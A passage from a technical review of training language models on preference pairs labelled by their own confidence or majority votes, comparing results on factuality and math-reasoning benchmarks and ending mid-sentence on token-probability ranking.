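Sharpening should move accuracy toward the fraction of questions on which the model's leading answer is correct, and experiments can check this. Suppose a model faces ten questions. On six, the correct answer has a share of 0.5 and two wrong answers have 0.3 and 0.2. On the other four, a wrong answer has 0.5 and the correct one has 0.3. A single sampled response is right 42% of the time. Applying the formula with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 49%, and $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 54%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each question's leading answer takes all the probability, so accuracy approaches 60%.

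The starting model would also score 60% if it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. So sharpening alone can raise the accuracy of a single response to the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Any gain beyond that needs another explanation. A rise in majority-vote accuracy does too, because sharpening doesn't change how the answers rank, so the most common answer to each question should stay the same.

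By the same prediction, training should lower accuracy where the model's most likely answer is usually wrong. If the correct answer is the most likely one on only three of the ten questions, single-response accuracy should fall from 36% toward 30%. Confidence pairs should therefore help most on material where the model is usually right.

The test requires both accuracies to be measured on the same questions. The starting model's single-response score should come from ordinary sampling, because greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is already a form of sharpening. The ceiling is slightly less exact when two answers are nearly tied. If the leading answer has probability 0.30 and the runner-up 0.29, mild sharpening can raise both, so partial sharpening may beat the ceiling on such questions, although a vote among a few dozen samples would also pick the runner-up nearly half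 the time. The vote is also only an approximate ceiling when the builder ranks whole texts by their probability, because sharpening then favors the answer with the most probable text, as with answers A and B above.

A score below the ceiling doesn't show that sharpening caused the gain, either, because learning the answer format can produce the same gain. A response that never states a final answer counts as wrong when scored alone, but majority voting typically excludes it. A model that only learns to finish its answers will therefore move towards its old majority-vote score. It can pass that score if, on some questions, hardly any of its earlier samples ended in a readable answer.

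A model can also get past the ceiling by generalizing across prompts, which the one-question formula leaves out. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a pair from one problem changes its behaviour on others. Suppose a model handles percentage discounts correctly in five of eight samples when the problem is short, but in only three of eight when it is wordy. Pairs from the short problems favour the correct method. If training strengthens that method wherever it applies, it may become the most common one on the wordy problems too, and the correct answer would then win votes it used to lose. A wrong method could spread in the same way if it is the most common one on the training problems.

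## Factual claims ranked by the model's own confidence

Voting among samples requires final answers that a program can compare, but a biography contains perhaps twenty small claims, some right and some wrong, rather than a single answer. In 2023, Tian and colleagues instead scored each claim separately and averaged the scores. Much of the later work on factuality pairs builds on their method or criticizes it.

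### From a biography to a score

The 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 then listed the factual claims in each response and rewrote every claim as a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question specifies an instrument because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split its answers between "cello" and "basketball", which would understate its confidence that he plays the cello.

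Llama-1 answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped matching answers and used the largest group's share as the confidence for that claim, so if 15 of the 20 answers were "cello", the confidence was 0.75. A response's score was the average confidence of its claims. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the chosen response, however small the gap. Ten biographies per subject make 45 pairs, so the 296 training subjects yielded up to 13,320 pairs.

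Ranking by the probability of the whole text would have taken much less computation, but that probability also depends on wording, so a false claim in a common phrase could rank above a true one in an unusual phrase. Turning both "Ma was born in Paris" and "Ma first drew breath in the French capital" into the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" removes the difference in wording.

But it also removes the answer the biography gave. A sample biography in Tian and colleagues' paper gives Ma's birth year as 1951, but he was born in 1955. If 18 of the 20 resampled answers are 1955, the false claim scores 0.9, the same as the true one would. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) criticises the score for depending on the questions and ignoring the claims. The score measures whether a response sticks to subjects on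 which the model answers consistently. That should still favour accurate responses on average, because a model that answers 1955 nine times in ten will usually write 1955 in a biography too.

### Fewer errors, and often fewer facts

For comparison, Tian and colleagues built a second set of pairs using FActScore, an automatic checker that scored each response by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. They tested on 59 new people and 50 new medical conditions. The Llama-1 and Llama-2 starting models had already received supervised training on the sampled responses, while Llama-2-Chat was a finished chatbot. The table gives correct and incorrect facts per response.

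| Model and task | Before DPO | Confidence pairs | Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.03 / 6.41 | 20.91 / 4.84 | 19.94 / 4.06 |
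| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.63 / 5.50 | 10.34 / 5.69 | 9.38 / 5.25 |

The confidence samples for every run came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 models learned from an older model's confidence. Strictly, only the Llama-1 rows show a model learning from its own confidence.

On Llama-1 biographies, training cut errors from 12.16 to 2.94 per biography, partly because the model made fewer claims, 13.53 per biography, down from 25.94. Dropping claims at random would have reduced errors to 6.34. By this estimate, writing less accounts for 63% of the reduction on Llama-1 biographies and about 40% on both Llama-2 tasks. On Llama-1 medical answers, the trained model wrote more and made more errors, and the share of correct facts barely changed, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

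The part of the improvement that brevity doesn't explain may not reflect better knowledge either. A model that skips the obscure school and keeps the famous film will have a higher share of correct facts without answering any single question better than before. Distinguishing better knowledge from a safer choice of facts would require asking the model the same questions before and after training, because counts per response can't separate the two.

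The Wikipedia pairs produced more correct facts than the confidence pairs for the two models with supervised training, except on Llama-1 medical answers. A likely reason is how the two scores treat a true but obscure claim. The Wikipedia score counts the claim as 1 if Wikipedia supports it, while the confidence score counts it as 0.5 if the model gives the right answer in only half its samples, which lowers the average. For example, a biography with three claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 averages 0.92. Adding two true claims at 0.7 lowers the average to 0.83, so the shorter biography becomes the preferred one in the pair. Neither score penalizes leaving a fact out, but the confidence score penalizes including some true facts.

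DoLa, which picks each token by contrasting the predictions of different layers, came close to the results of preference training on Llama-1 biographies without any such training, with 11.75 correct and 3.84 incorrect facts. On Llama-2 biographies, it made more errors than the starting model.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) properly controls for the effect of making fewer claims, though it uses supervised training on edited text instead of preference pairs. Three 7-billion-parameter models wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. A small classifier used each model's internal states to predict which claims were false, and the researchers deleted those claims and trained the models on the remaining text. In the control, they kept the same number of claims but chose them at random. For Mistral on biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 29.6% to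 53.4% with random deletion and to 76.6% with the classifier. Across the nine combinations of model and subject, random deletion produced 19% to 67% of the classifier's gain. Random deletion also increased refusals in every case, which may account for some of its gain.

The model's confidence therefore carries real information about which claims are true, and using it helps more than favoring shorter answers in most of these cases. But Mistral's biographies shrank from 63.1 claims to 10.5, and its refusal rate rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. The classifier was also trained on externally checked claims about 250 other people, so the method relied partly on outside labels.

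The same experiments contradict the ranking in Tian's table. Models trained on text filtered by the classifier were up to 8 percentage points more accurate than models trained on text filtered against reference documents, even though the classifier-filtered text was less accurate. The researchers suspect that training a model on claims it doesn't recognize encourages it to make things up.

### Plainer sentences

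Tian and colleagues also describe the output of both tuned variants as more direct and less conversational than the starting model's, with simpler sentences and sometimes with life events out of order. They based this description of the confidence variant on reading samples. GPT-4 rated only the Wikipedia variant, which it found less conversational than the starting model in 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 comparisons and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 comparisons.

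People who checked Llama-1 biographies against the relevant Wikipedia articles rated them 58.2% accurate before training and 84.6% accurate after training on Wikipedia pairs. The confidence variant had no such human check, so its gains were measured only by the automatic count. One of its printed samples dates the film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, in the same encyclopedic tone as the true statements around it.

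A plain style could come with the choice of safe facts, or the pairs could teach it directly if the higher-scoring responses happened to be plainer. Formatting and length can act as shortcuts in a similar way. Factual labels don't rule out the pairs teaching style directly. In a synthetic set of question-and-answer pairs from *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), built without confidence scores, the rejected response was factually wrong in only about a third of pairs, and the rest differed only in style.

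### Crude matching beat a language model

Grouping the resampled answers takes some judgement, since "cello" and "a cello" should count as one answer. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of grouping them, with 12 samples per question. They used a string match that ignores words such as "a" and "the" and requires the rest to be identical, and they separately used GPT-3.5 to check whether two answers meant the same thing.

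String matching produced better preference pairs than GPT-3.5. After training, 84.0% of facts in biographies were correct with string matching and 79.4% with GPT-3.5, though the medical results were almost level at 67.3% and 66.8%. String matching also led when entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups, replaced the largest group's share, by 81.0% to 77.8% on biographies and 71.1% to 66.1% on medicine. It produced fewer errors in all four comparisons but also fewer correct facts in three of them, so some of its lead may again come from giving up correct facts to avoid errors.

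They conjecture that string matching makes consistent errors, while GPT-3.5's errors vary. Suppose two biographies deserve scores of 0.80 and 0.70. If string matching lowers both by 0.15, they get 0.65 and 0.55, and the preference label is still right. If GPT-3.5 is closer on average but lowers the first by 0.08 and raises the second by 0.08, they get 0.72 and 0.78, and the label is reversed.

The paper describes the consistent error as an underestimate of entropy. This seems backwards, because failing to match "cello" with "violoncello" makes answers look more scattered than they are. The argument works whichever direction the error runs, but it remains a guess because the paper never measured how many labels each method got wrong.

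### Re-runs and successors

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, re-ran the confidence method on biographies and got a much weaker result. For Llama-1, correct facts rose from 7.70 to 10.98 per response and errors from 16.92 to 21.33, while the share of correct facts stayed at about 31%. Both counts also rose for Llama-2. They suggest the result may be weaker because they used far fewer training prompts. If so, the method needs a large number of prompts, even though it needs no human labels.

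Zhang and colleagues' own method scores the claim itself, which avoids the birth-year problem. The model reads a question and a proposed answer, and its probability of replying "True" is the confidence. Without further training of the evaluator, this method made Llama-1's biographies shorter and only slightly more accurate (31.3%). Llama-2's confidence scores barely beat chance at separating true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions (AUROC 0.513), but did better on common-sense questions (0.798). Zhang and colleagues then trained the evaluator on questions with known answers. Pairs from the improved evaluator raised Llama-1's accuracy to 38.3%, with more correct facts and fewer errors, but their labels depended partly on those known answers.

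The closest successor is the 2025 method of Chen and colleagues, which drops GPT-3.5 and the questions. The model writes 30 responses to a prompt, a program splits them into sentences, and a small embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds 1 to its response's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts 1 if it is alone in its group. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

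Because the score is a sum, leaving out a sentence that other samples contain costs a point, so omission is no longer free. Leaving out a sentence that appears nowhere else gains a point. Which effect wins depends on the model. Llama-3-8B had 1.8 inconsistent groups for each consistent one, and its chosen responses were slightly longer than its rejected ones. Phi-3-mini had three, and its chosen responses were shorter. Training amplified this difference:

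| Model and test set | Share correct, before → after | Claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 121.2 → 143.8 |
| Llama-3, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 61 → 68 |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 90.2 → 70.7 |
| Phi-3, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 88.4 → 67.1 |

Multiplying the columns gives rough counts. Errors in Phi-3's biographies fell from about 52 to 32, while correct facts fell from about 37 to 35, which is a good tradeoff. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, Llama-3 gained about 21 correct facts and one error.

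Brevity alone can't explain the Phi-3 result. When Chen and colleagues always chose the shortest response and rejected a random one, the trained model wrote only 10.6 claims per biography, and just 42.8% of them were correct. Picking the most consistent response from samples taken from Phi-3 before this training gave 45.7%, against 51.8% for a single response from the model trained on consistency. This comparison resembles the majority-vote test for sharpening, and the trained model passes it, with two caveats. Its responses were shorter and contained fewer correct facts in total, and choosing one whole response is a weaker filter than voting on every fact. A second round of training made the responses more consistent but less accurate, with 48.2% of claims correct.

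These three papers contain 14 before-and-after comparisons of training on confidence pairs, excluding those that use the evaluator trained on known answers. The share of correct facts rose in all 14, sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The numbers of correct and incorrect facts rose or fell together in every comparison except Llama-2-Chat on biographies. Training on confidence pairs seems to raise the share of correct facts fairly reliably, but it also makes the model write more in some cases and less in others, which a builder who looks only at the percentage will miss.

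### Do they count what is missing?

The papers mostly don't identify which facts a model stops stating. Tian et al. and Zhang et al. count the correct facts in a response, which can show that some were lost but not which ones. On LongFact, Chen et al. also report a score that combines precision (the share of stated facts that are correct) with recall, and Llama-3's score rose from 75.9 to 83.8. Recall here compares the number of supported facts with a fixed target, so any supported fact counts toward it. Chen et al. don't report this score for Phi-3, the model that lost claims.

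Where researchers do measure recall, the losses can be severe. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that uses the model's own probability of "True" to improve precision. On LongFact, this baseline raised precision from 0.685 to 0.718 but cut recall from 0.614 to 0.232. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 8.6% of the time.

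To build a checklist of facts for each prompt, they sample eight responses, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones. A new response loses reward for each listed fact it omits. Most of their runs use reinforcement learning, but when they used DPO with the same scores, recall on LongFact rose from 0.403 to 0.432 and precision from 0.760 to 0.779. So preference pairs can improve both, at least when the score counts omissions and the facts are checked against a source outside the model. Builders who label pairs by checked precision alone have to add a separate safeguard against shorter responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) accepts a pair only if the two lengths differ by at most 10%.

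The 2026 work has moved away from ranking whole responses by confidence. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train a model to check its own answer for consistency and abstain if the check fails. They report that hallucinations fell by 9.7 to 53.3% and recall by 0.4 to 5.7%. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) delete the facts the model is least confident in from a response until an external check finds it accurate enough, then train on the result so that users can request a level of accuracy. When asked for biographies with no errors, the trained model produced them 23.6% of the time and the untrained model never did. Gong, Chen and colleagues count the facts that remain in a response, but not those left out.

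In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) also use DPO, but to train the model's stated confidence. Both responses in a pair make the same claims and differ only in the confidence stated beside each one, and an external check decides which confidence is better. On biographies, this stage cut the ECE from 0.438 to 0.195. They trained for accuracy separately because rewarding both at once pushed the model towards high confidence in everything. They report that recall, measured against reference lists of facts, stays close to the original model's. The system removes claims only after training, when it drops every claim below a confidence threshold set by the user, who can lower the threshold to get the doubtful claims back.

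## Reasoning answers ranked by votes among the model's samples

A mathematics problem usually has a single final answer, so a builder can count how many of the model's samples give each answer without having to split the responses into claims. The best-known method that does this is Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, which Prasad and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Self-consistency means taking a majority vote among a model's samples.

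### The pair rule and the weighted loss

Each pair sets a response with the most common of eight sampled answers against one with the least common, and in the first round the top answer needs at least half of the votes. If several responses share an answer, the builder picks one at random. With $V(y)$ for the number of votes that a response's answer received and $k$ for the number of samples, the loss on a pair is

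$$\mathcal{L} = -w\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right], \qquad w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

The first term in the bracket is ordinary DPO. The second rewards the chosen response's probability, averaged over its $|y_w|$ tokens, which is the usual remedy for likelihood displacement. The weight $w$ multiplies both terms and equals the difference in vote share between the chosen and rejected answers. For the five-two-one split in the earlier arithmetic example, it is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. A split of seven to one gives 0.75, and a tie gives 0, so tied pairs add nothing to the loss.

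After each round, the trained model becomes the new reference model and generates the next set of responses. Llama-3 8B Instruct also generates new problems, which go through the same vote filter. As the model becomes more consistent, its eight samples often all give the same answer, leaving none to reject, so Prasad and colleagues draw eight more at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied.

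The method uses some labels, though not to build the pairs. On both mathematics datasets, about 800 problems with known answers were used to choose the settings, including the vote threshold, and the training checkpoint to keep.

### Accuracy over the rounds

The starting model was Llama-3 8B Base, which has had no instruction tuning. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. In the table, "greedy" is the accuracy of one greedily decoded response and "vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer among eight samples, both in percent.

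| Training | GSM8K greedy | GSM8K vote | MATH greedy | MATH vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17 | 51.80 | 14.46 | 18.20 |
| Vote pairs, round 1 | 61.03 | 71.49 | 17.36 | 25.70 |
| Vote pairs, round 2 | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |
| Vote pairs, round 3 | 64.21 | 70.81 | 19.76 | 24.66 |
| Answer-key pairs, round 2 | 64.29 | 72.56 | 20.32 | 26.88 |
| Reward-model pairs, round 2 | 50.11 | 61.25 | 18.08 | 22.64 |
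| Imitating majority responses, round 2 | 56.71 | 62.55 | 16.96 | 20.20 |

The 22.74-point gain on GSM8K took two rounds. The paper attributes it to a single round in one sentence, but the first round's gain was 19.86 points.

After two rounds of training, pairs ranked by votes came within a point of pairs ranked by an answer key in greedy accuracy. The comparison slightly favors votes, because only the vote runs also trained on invented problems. When Prasad and colleagues combined the answer key with invented problems, greedy accuracy reached 66.64% on GSM8K and 20.48% on MATH. The rejected responses also seem to matter, since accuracy on GSM8K was 7.2 points lower when the model imitated majority responses without them.

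ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. Llama-3 8B Instruct's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.0% after one round of training and 18.1% after two, just above the 17.2% of the much larger Llama-3 70B Instruct. Nearly all of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while on hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. The share of individual cells filled in correctly fell in the second round, from 47.6% to 45.2%. The training set included the test puzzles, without solutions, because no others were public. The 70B model had no such training, so the comparison is weak evidence about general ability at logic puzzles.

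### Past the old majority vote

Sharpening alone should not make a single response more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. On GSM8K, however, the trained model's greedy accuracy was 63.91%, compared with 51.80% for the starting model's vote. An appendix to the paper lists the vote's accuracy as 58.80%, so one of the two figures is presumably a typing error, but the trained model's accuracy is higher than both.

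The result is closer on MATH, where greedy accuracy was below the original model's vote of 18.20% after one round of training and 1.5 points above it after two. Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.1 8B Base, and greedy accuracy after training beat the original model's vote on GSM8K (64.22% against 59.59%) but not on MATH (23.20% against 24.62%). The vote was also easier to beat because it used only eight samples. When answers scatter, as they do on MATH, eight samples often miss the model's most likely answer, and a vote among a hundred would probably have scored higher.

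Learning the answer format could account for much of the excess. The prompt asked for the GSM8K answer on a new line after four hash marks, and a model without instruction tuning had to follow this format without seeing an example. Prasad and colleagues don't report how many of its responses lacked a readable answer. Other groups' scores for the same models give some idea of how much the format mattered. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists Llama-3.1 8B at 56.7% on GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt and at 20.3% on MATH with four. The untrained model's scores without examples were 43.14% and 15.70%. The examples therefore gave about 64% of the gain that two rounds of training gave on GSM8K, and about 61% on MATH. For Llama-3 8B Base, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 55.30% and 20.50%, and the MATH figure is higher than the trained model's 19.72%. These are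 rough estimates, because solved examples can convey more than a format and the groups' prompts and grading may differ. Still, most of the 22.74 points look like ability that the base model already had but didn't show.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model removes most of the format problem. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, re-ran the vote method on four such models and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. After two rounds, greedy accuracy had risen in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, mostly by a few points or less. It never exceeded the accuracy of the starting model's eight-way vote, and matched it only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it rose from 71.3% to 81.6%.

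We would expect this result from sharpening. But models trained on pairs built with the answer key also scored below the original model's vote in all 16 combinations, so the limit isn't specific to vote labels. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Prasad and colleagues used, so training may have ended before the models improved as much as they could.

Sharpening should also leave the majority answer unchanged, yet vote accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 20 points in the first round (about 13 if the appendix is right). One round of other kinds of training also raised it, to 72.93% with answer-key pairs, 69.98% with pairs ranked by a reward model and 63.91% with plain imitation. With the reward-model pairs, greedy accuracy was still only 48.67%. Since the labels were so different, the model more likely learned to finish its answers properly than learned the same new arithmetic from each.

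After the first round, the results for Llama-3 look much more like sharpening. The top answer's vote share rose with every round on all three datasets, while vote accuracy on GSM8K stayed near 71%. Greedy accuracy rose slowly towards that level, and the benefit of voting shrank from 10.5 points to 7.2 and then 6.6. Prasad and colleagues suspect that agreement rose because of better accuracy, the loss of diversity that preference training usually brings, and the transfer of the majority vote into single responses. Llama-3.1's vote accuracy, however, kept rising in the second round, from 71.95% to 75.13% on GSM8K and from 27.74% to 30.10% on MATH, which sharpening can't easily explain.

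### Fewer pairs or cleaner pairs

A higher vote threshold gives fewer but better pairs. Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold on MATH and used the answer key afterwards to measure how much more often the chosen response was correct than the rejected one. Two different answers can't normally both be right, so this difference equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones. If the difference is 57 points and pairs with two wrong answers count as label noise, the noise is between about 22% of pairs, if every bad pair is reversed, and 43%, if every bad pair has two wrong answers.

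| Vote threshold | Accuracy difference | Pairs | Label noise | Correct minus reversed pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 points | 6,700 | 41–82% | 1,210 | 15.44% |
| 0.3 | 44 points | 2,400 | 28–56% | 1,060 | 16.34% |
| 0.5 | 57 points | 1,800 | 22–43% | 1,030 | 17.36% |
| 0.7 | 68 points | about 700 | 16–32% | 480 | 14.76% |

The noise ranges and net counts follow from the paper's figures by arithmetic. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removes thousands of uninformative or reversed pairs while hardly changing the net number of correctly ordered pairs, and accuracy rises by 1.9 points. So the bad pairs did some harm, but not a great deal given that they may have made up most of the data. At 0.7, the net count halves and most of the gain disappears.

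Besides changing the amount of noise, a stricter threshold keeps easier problems and, with a fixed number of passes over the data, leads to fewer training steps. With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the difference between the 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds could be due to sampling error.

Hard problems also yield few pairs. At a threshold of one half, Llama-3 produced usable votes on about 5,300 of the 6,700 GSM8K training problems but on only 600 of the 6,700 from MATH. Using an answer key for MATH gave 2,700 pairs.

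Weighting pairs by the vote gap helped modestly. Without it, greedy accuracy was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 points lower on MATH after the first round, and about one point lower on both after the second. The paper's own table shows one exception, although the paper describes the weighted loss as better in every case: in the second round on MATH, the unweighted model had higher vote accuracy, at 25.58% against 24.58%. Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on vote pairs with plain DPO, leaving out both the weight and the extra term. The model scored 81.3% on GSM8K, against 81.6% with the full loss.

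The effect may be small partly because the weight ignores the runner-up. Eight votes split 4–3–1 give a pair the same weight, 0.375, as eight votes split 4–1–1–1–1. The second split is much better evidence for the leading answer, since no other answer has more than one vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), on votes as a reward in reinforcement learning, separates the two cases by accepting a majority label only if the top answer has both enough votes and a clear lead over the second.

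The reward-model pairs in the first table came from ArmoRM, a publicly available model that scores whole responses. On all three datasets, ArmoRM ranked a wrong response above a correct one more often than voting did, while voting produced more ties. A tie has zero weight in the loss, so the model learns nothing from that problem but isn't trained to prefer a wrong answer. ArmoRM's training data included the GSM8K and MATH training problems, which should have helped it on those datasets. On ZebraLogic, which it hadn't been trained on, voting ordered 12.3% more pairs correctly, and a round of training on ArmoRM's pairs lowered puzzle accuracy from 11.6% to 11.3%.

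### Mistakes that win the vote

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer because the sample happens to miss the model's usual answer, or because the usual answer is itself wrong. More samples reduce only the first kind of error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for questions with two possible answers. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time, a vote among 9 samples is wrong in about 27% of cases, and a vote among 33 in about 12%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are wrong in 73% and 88% of cases, so extra samples make the label more likely to be wrong.

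Extra samples do help on material the model mostly gets right. On GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues measured the rank correlation between votes and correctness (1 is a perfect ranking). It was 0.39 with two samples, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. On the harder MATH problems, it was 0.68 with eight samples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the model's usual answer is wrong. Their method targets only the sampling errors, by making smaller updates on problems where the vote is weak. Without this adjustment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 72.3% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 73.3% with it.

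In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), Qwen3-4B attempted 29,434 problems eight times each. On 91% of them, at least half of the attempts agreed, and the majority answer was then correct 87% of the time. On 9,218 problems, no more than six attempts agreed. When at least half agreed on one of these problems, the majority answer was correct only 69% of the time. These figures imply that the majority was right on about 93% of the problems with seven or eight matching answers, but there were so many of these problems that they still accounted for around 40% of all the wrong majorities. A stricter threshold would therefore remove many errors but leave many others.

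*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models tested on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A consistency score separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5.

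A unanimous mistake does no harm under the vote rule because it leaves no response to reject and so makes no pair. But a mistake repeated in seven of eight samples makes a pair with a weight of 0.75. The extra high-temperature samples that Prasad and colleagues draw can also turn a unanimous mistake into a pair by supplying a rare different answer to reject, and that answer may be the right one.

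A second model could catch many of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this low overlap to improve error detection with a classifier that takes another model's internal states as input. But the classifier needs answers already marked right or wrong, and the preference label would no longer come from the policy's confidence alone.

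Voting works particularly badly on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because wrong answers are spread over so few options. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved did so by a larger margin. A model sharpened on such votes would therefore get worse at most of the questions while its average accuracy rose. High agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. In the group of questions with the most agreement, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama, which did better in its group with the least agreement.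 Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

### When wrong votes cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the vote pairs came so close to the answer key on GSM8K despite so many wrong votes. The explanation comes from reinforcement learning with a vote as the reward. Each training step sums the gradients of many problems, and one problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if they push the model in a common direction across problems.

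They tested this by deliberately flipping correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the update from clean labels, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at 1, within estimation error. When they instead flipped the labels of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, at the same overall rate, the cosine fell to 0.29. Labels from real majority votes gave a cosine of 0.997, so their errors behaved like random flips.

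This makes errors that repeat within a question less worrying. Ten pairs that all favour the same wrong answer may do little harm on other questions if the mistakes differ from question to question. But the result comes from a different algorithm, which samples fresh responses at every step. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble if a model revisits the same problems often enough for the errors to add up, and Prasad and colleagues trained for up to ten passes over each round's pairs. Errors on different questions also stop cancelling out if they push the model the same way. In the online training that *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes, the majority answer became "1" on nearly every problem, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

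### The reasoning behind the winning answer

Voting counts only final answers, so the chosen response can be any that reached the winning answer, even through two mistakes that cancel out. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to both vote pairs and answer-key pairs. They still use the answer key to separate correct from incorrect responses, but they then pair each incorrect response with whichever of the most similarly worded correct ones shares the most tokens with it at similar probabilities. The two responses should then differ mainly where the reasoning goes wrong.

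On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave 82.8% on GSM8K and 33.2% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 81.1% and 30.6% for ordinary answer-key pairs. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the advantage was under half a point on both. Closely matched pairs are also the most prone to likelihood displacement. The loss includes a term for the chosen response's own probability. Plain DPO on the same pairs gave slightly lower Llama scores, 81.9% and 31.8%.

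Filtering for correct answers may not help much if the reasoning behind them is poor. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model to judge responses about images, using pairs it had written itself. Judges trained on pairs built from the majority among 16 sampled answers scored 8.6% and 9.5% higher on two benchmarks than judges trained on pairs filtered by the known correct answer. Part of the advantage came from having more pairs, since performance fell when the researchers cut the majority set to the size of the filtered one. They also suspect that the filter kept judgments that were right for bad reasons, such as one that favoured the correct response for its style and missed a transcription error in the other.

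## Reasoning answers ranked by token probabilities

Token probabilities can score each response on its own, whereas a vote needs several responses that end in the same answer. Van Niekerk and colleagues build pairs from such scores in Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF). The chosen response in each pair has the higher probability disparity on its answer tokens. The label therefore depends only on the model's own confidence, with no vote, answer key or second model. The researchers also used the same kind of ranking to train with both DPO and PPO, and the results differed considerably.

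### Ten branches from ten first tokens

The responses come from chain-of-thought decoding, which Wang and Zhou introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024). A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model starts one response from each of its ten most probable first tokens and completes each greedily, so the ten responses all begin differently and there is no random sampling. Van Niekerk and colleagues rank the responses by the disparity of their answer tokens. Ten ranked responses can form up to 45 pairs, and they describe no minimum confidence gap.

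In one example, Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, for the total price of 16 glasses if each costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of that. The greedy response was just "$60.00", with a disparity of 0.029. The branch that started with the tenth most likely first token contained step-by-step reasoning and reached the correct answer, 64, with a disparity of 0.994. Most branches ended in 60, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

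The score can also rank a right answer last. Wang and Zhou asked a model whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. One branch gave the year, 1964, and then answered "even" with a disparity of 0.978. Another answered "even" without giving the year and had a disparity of 0.

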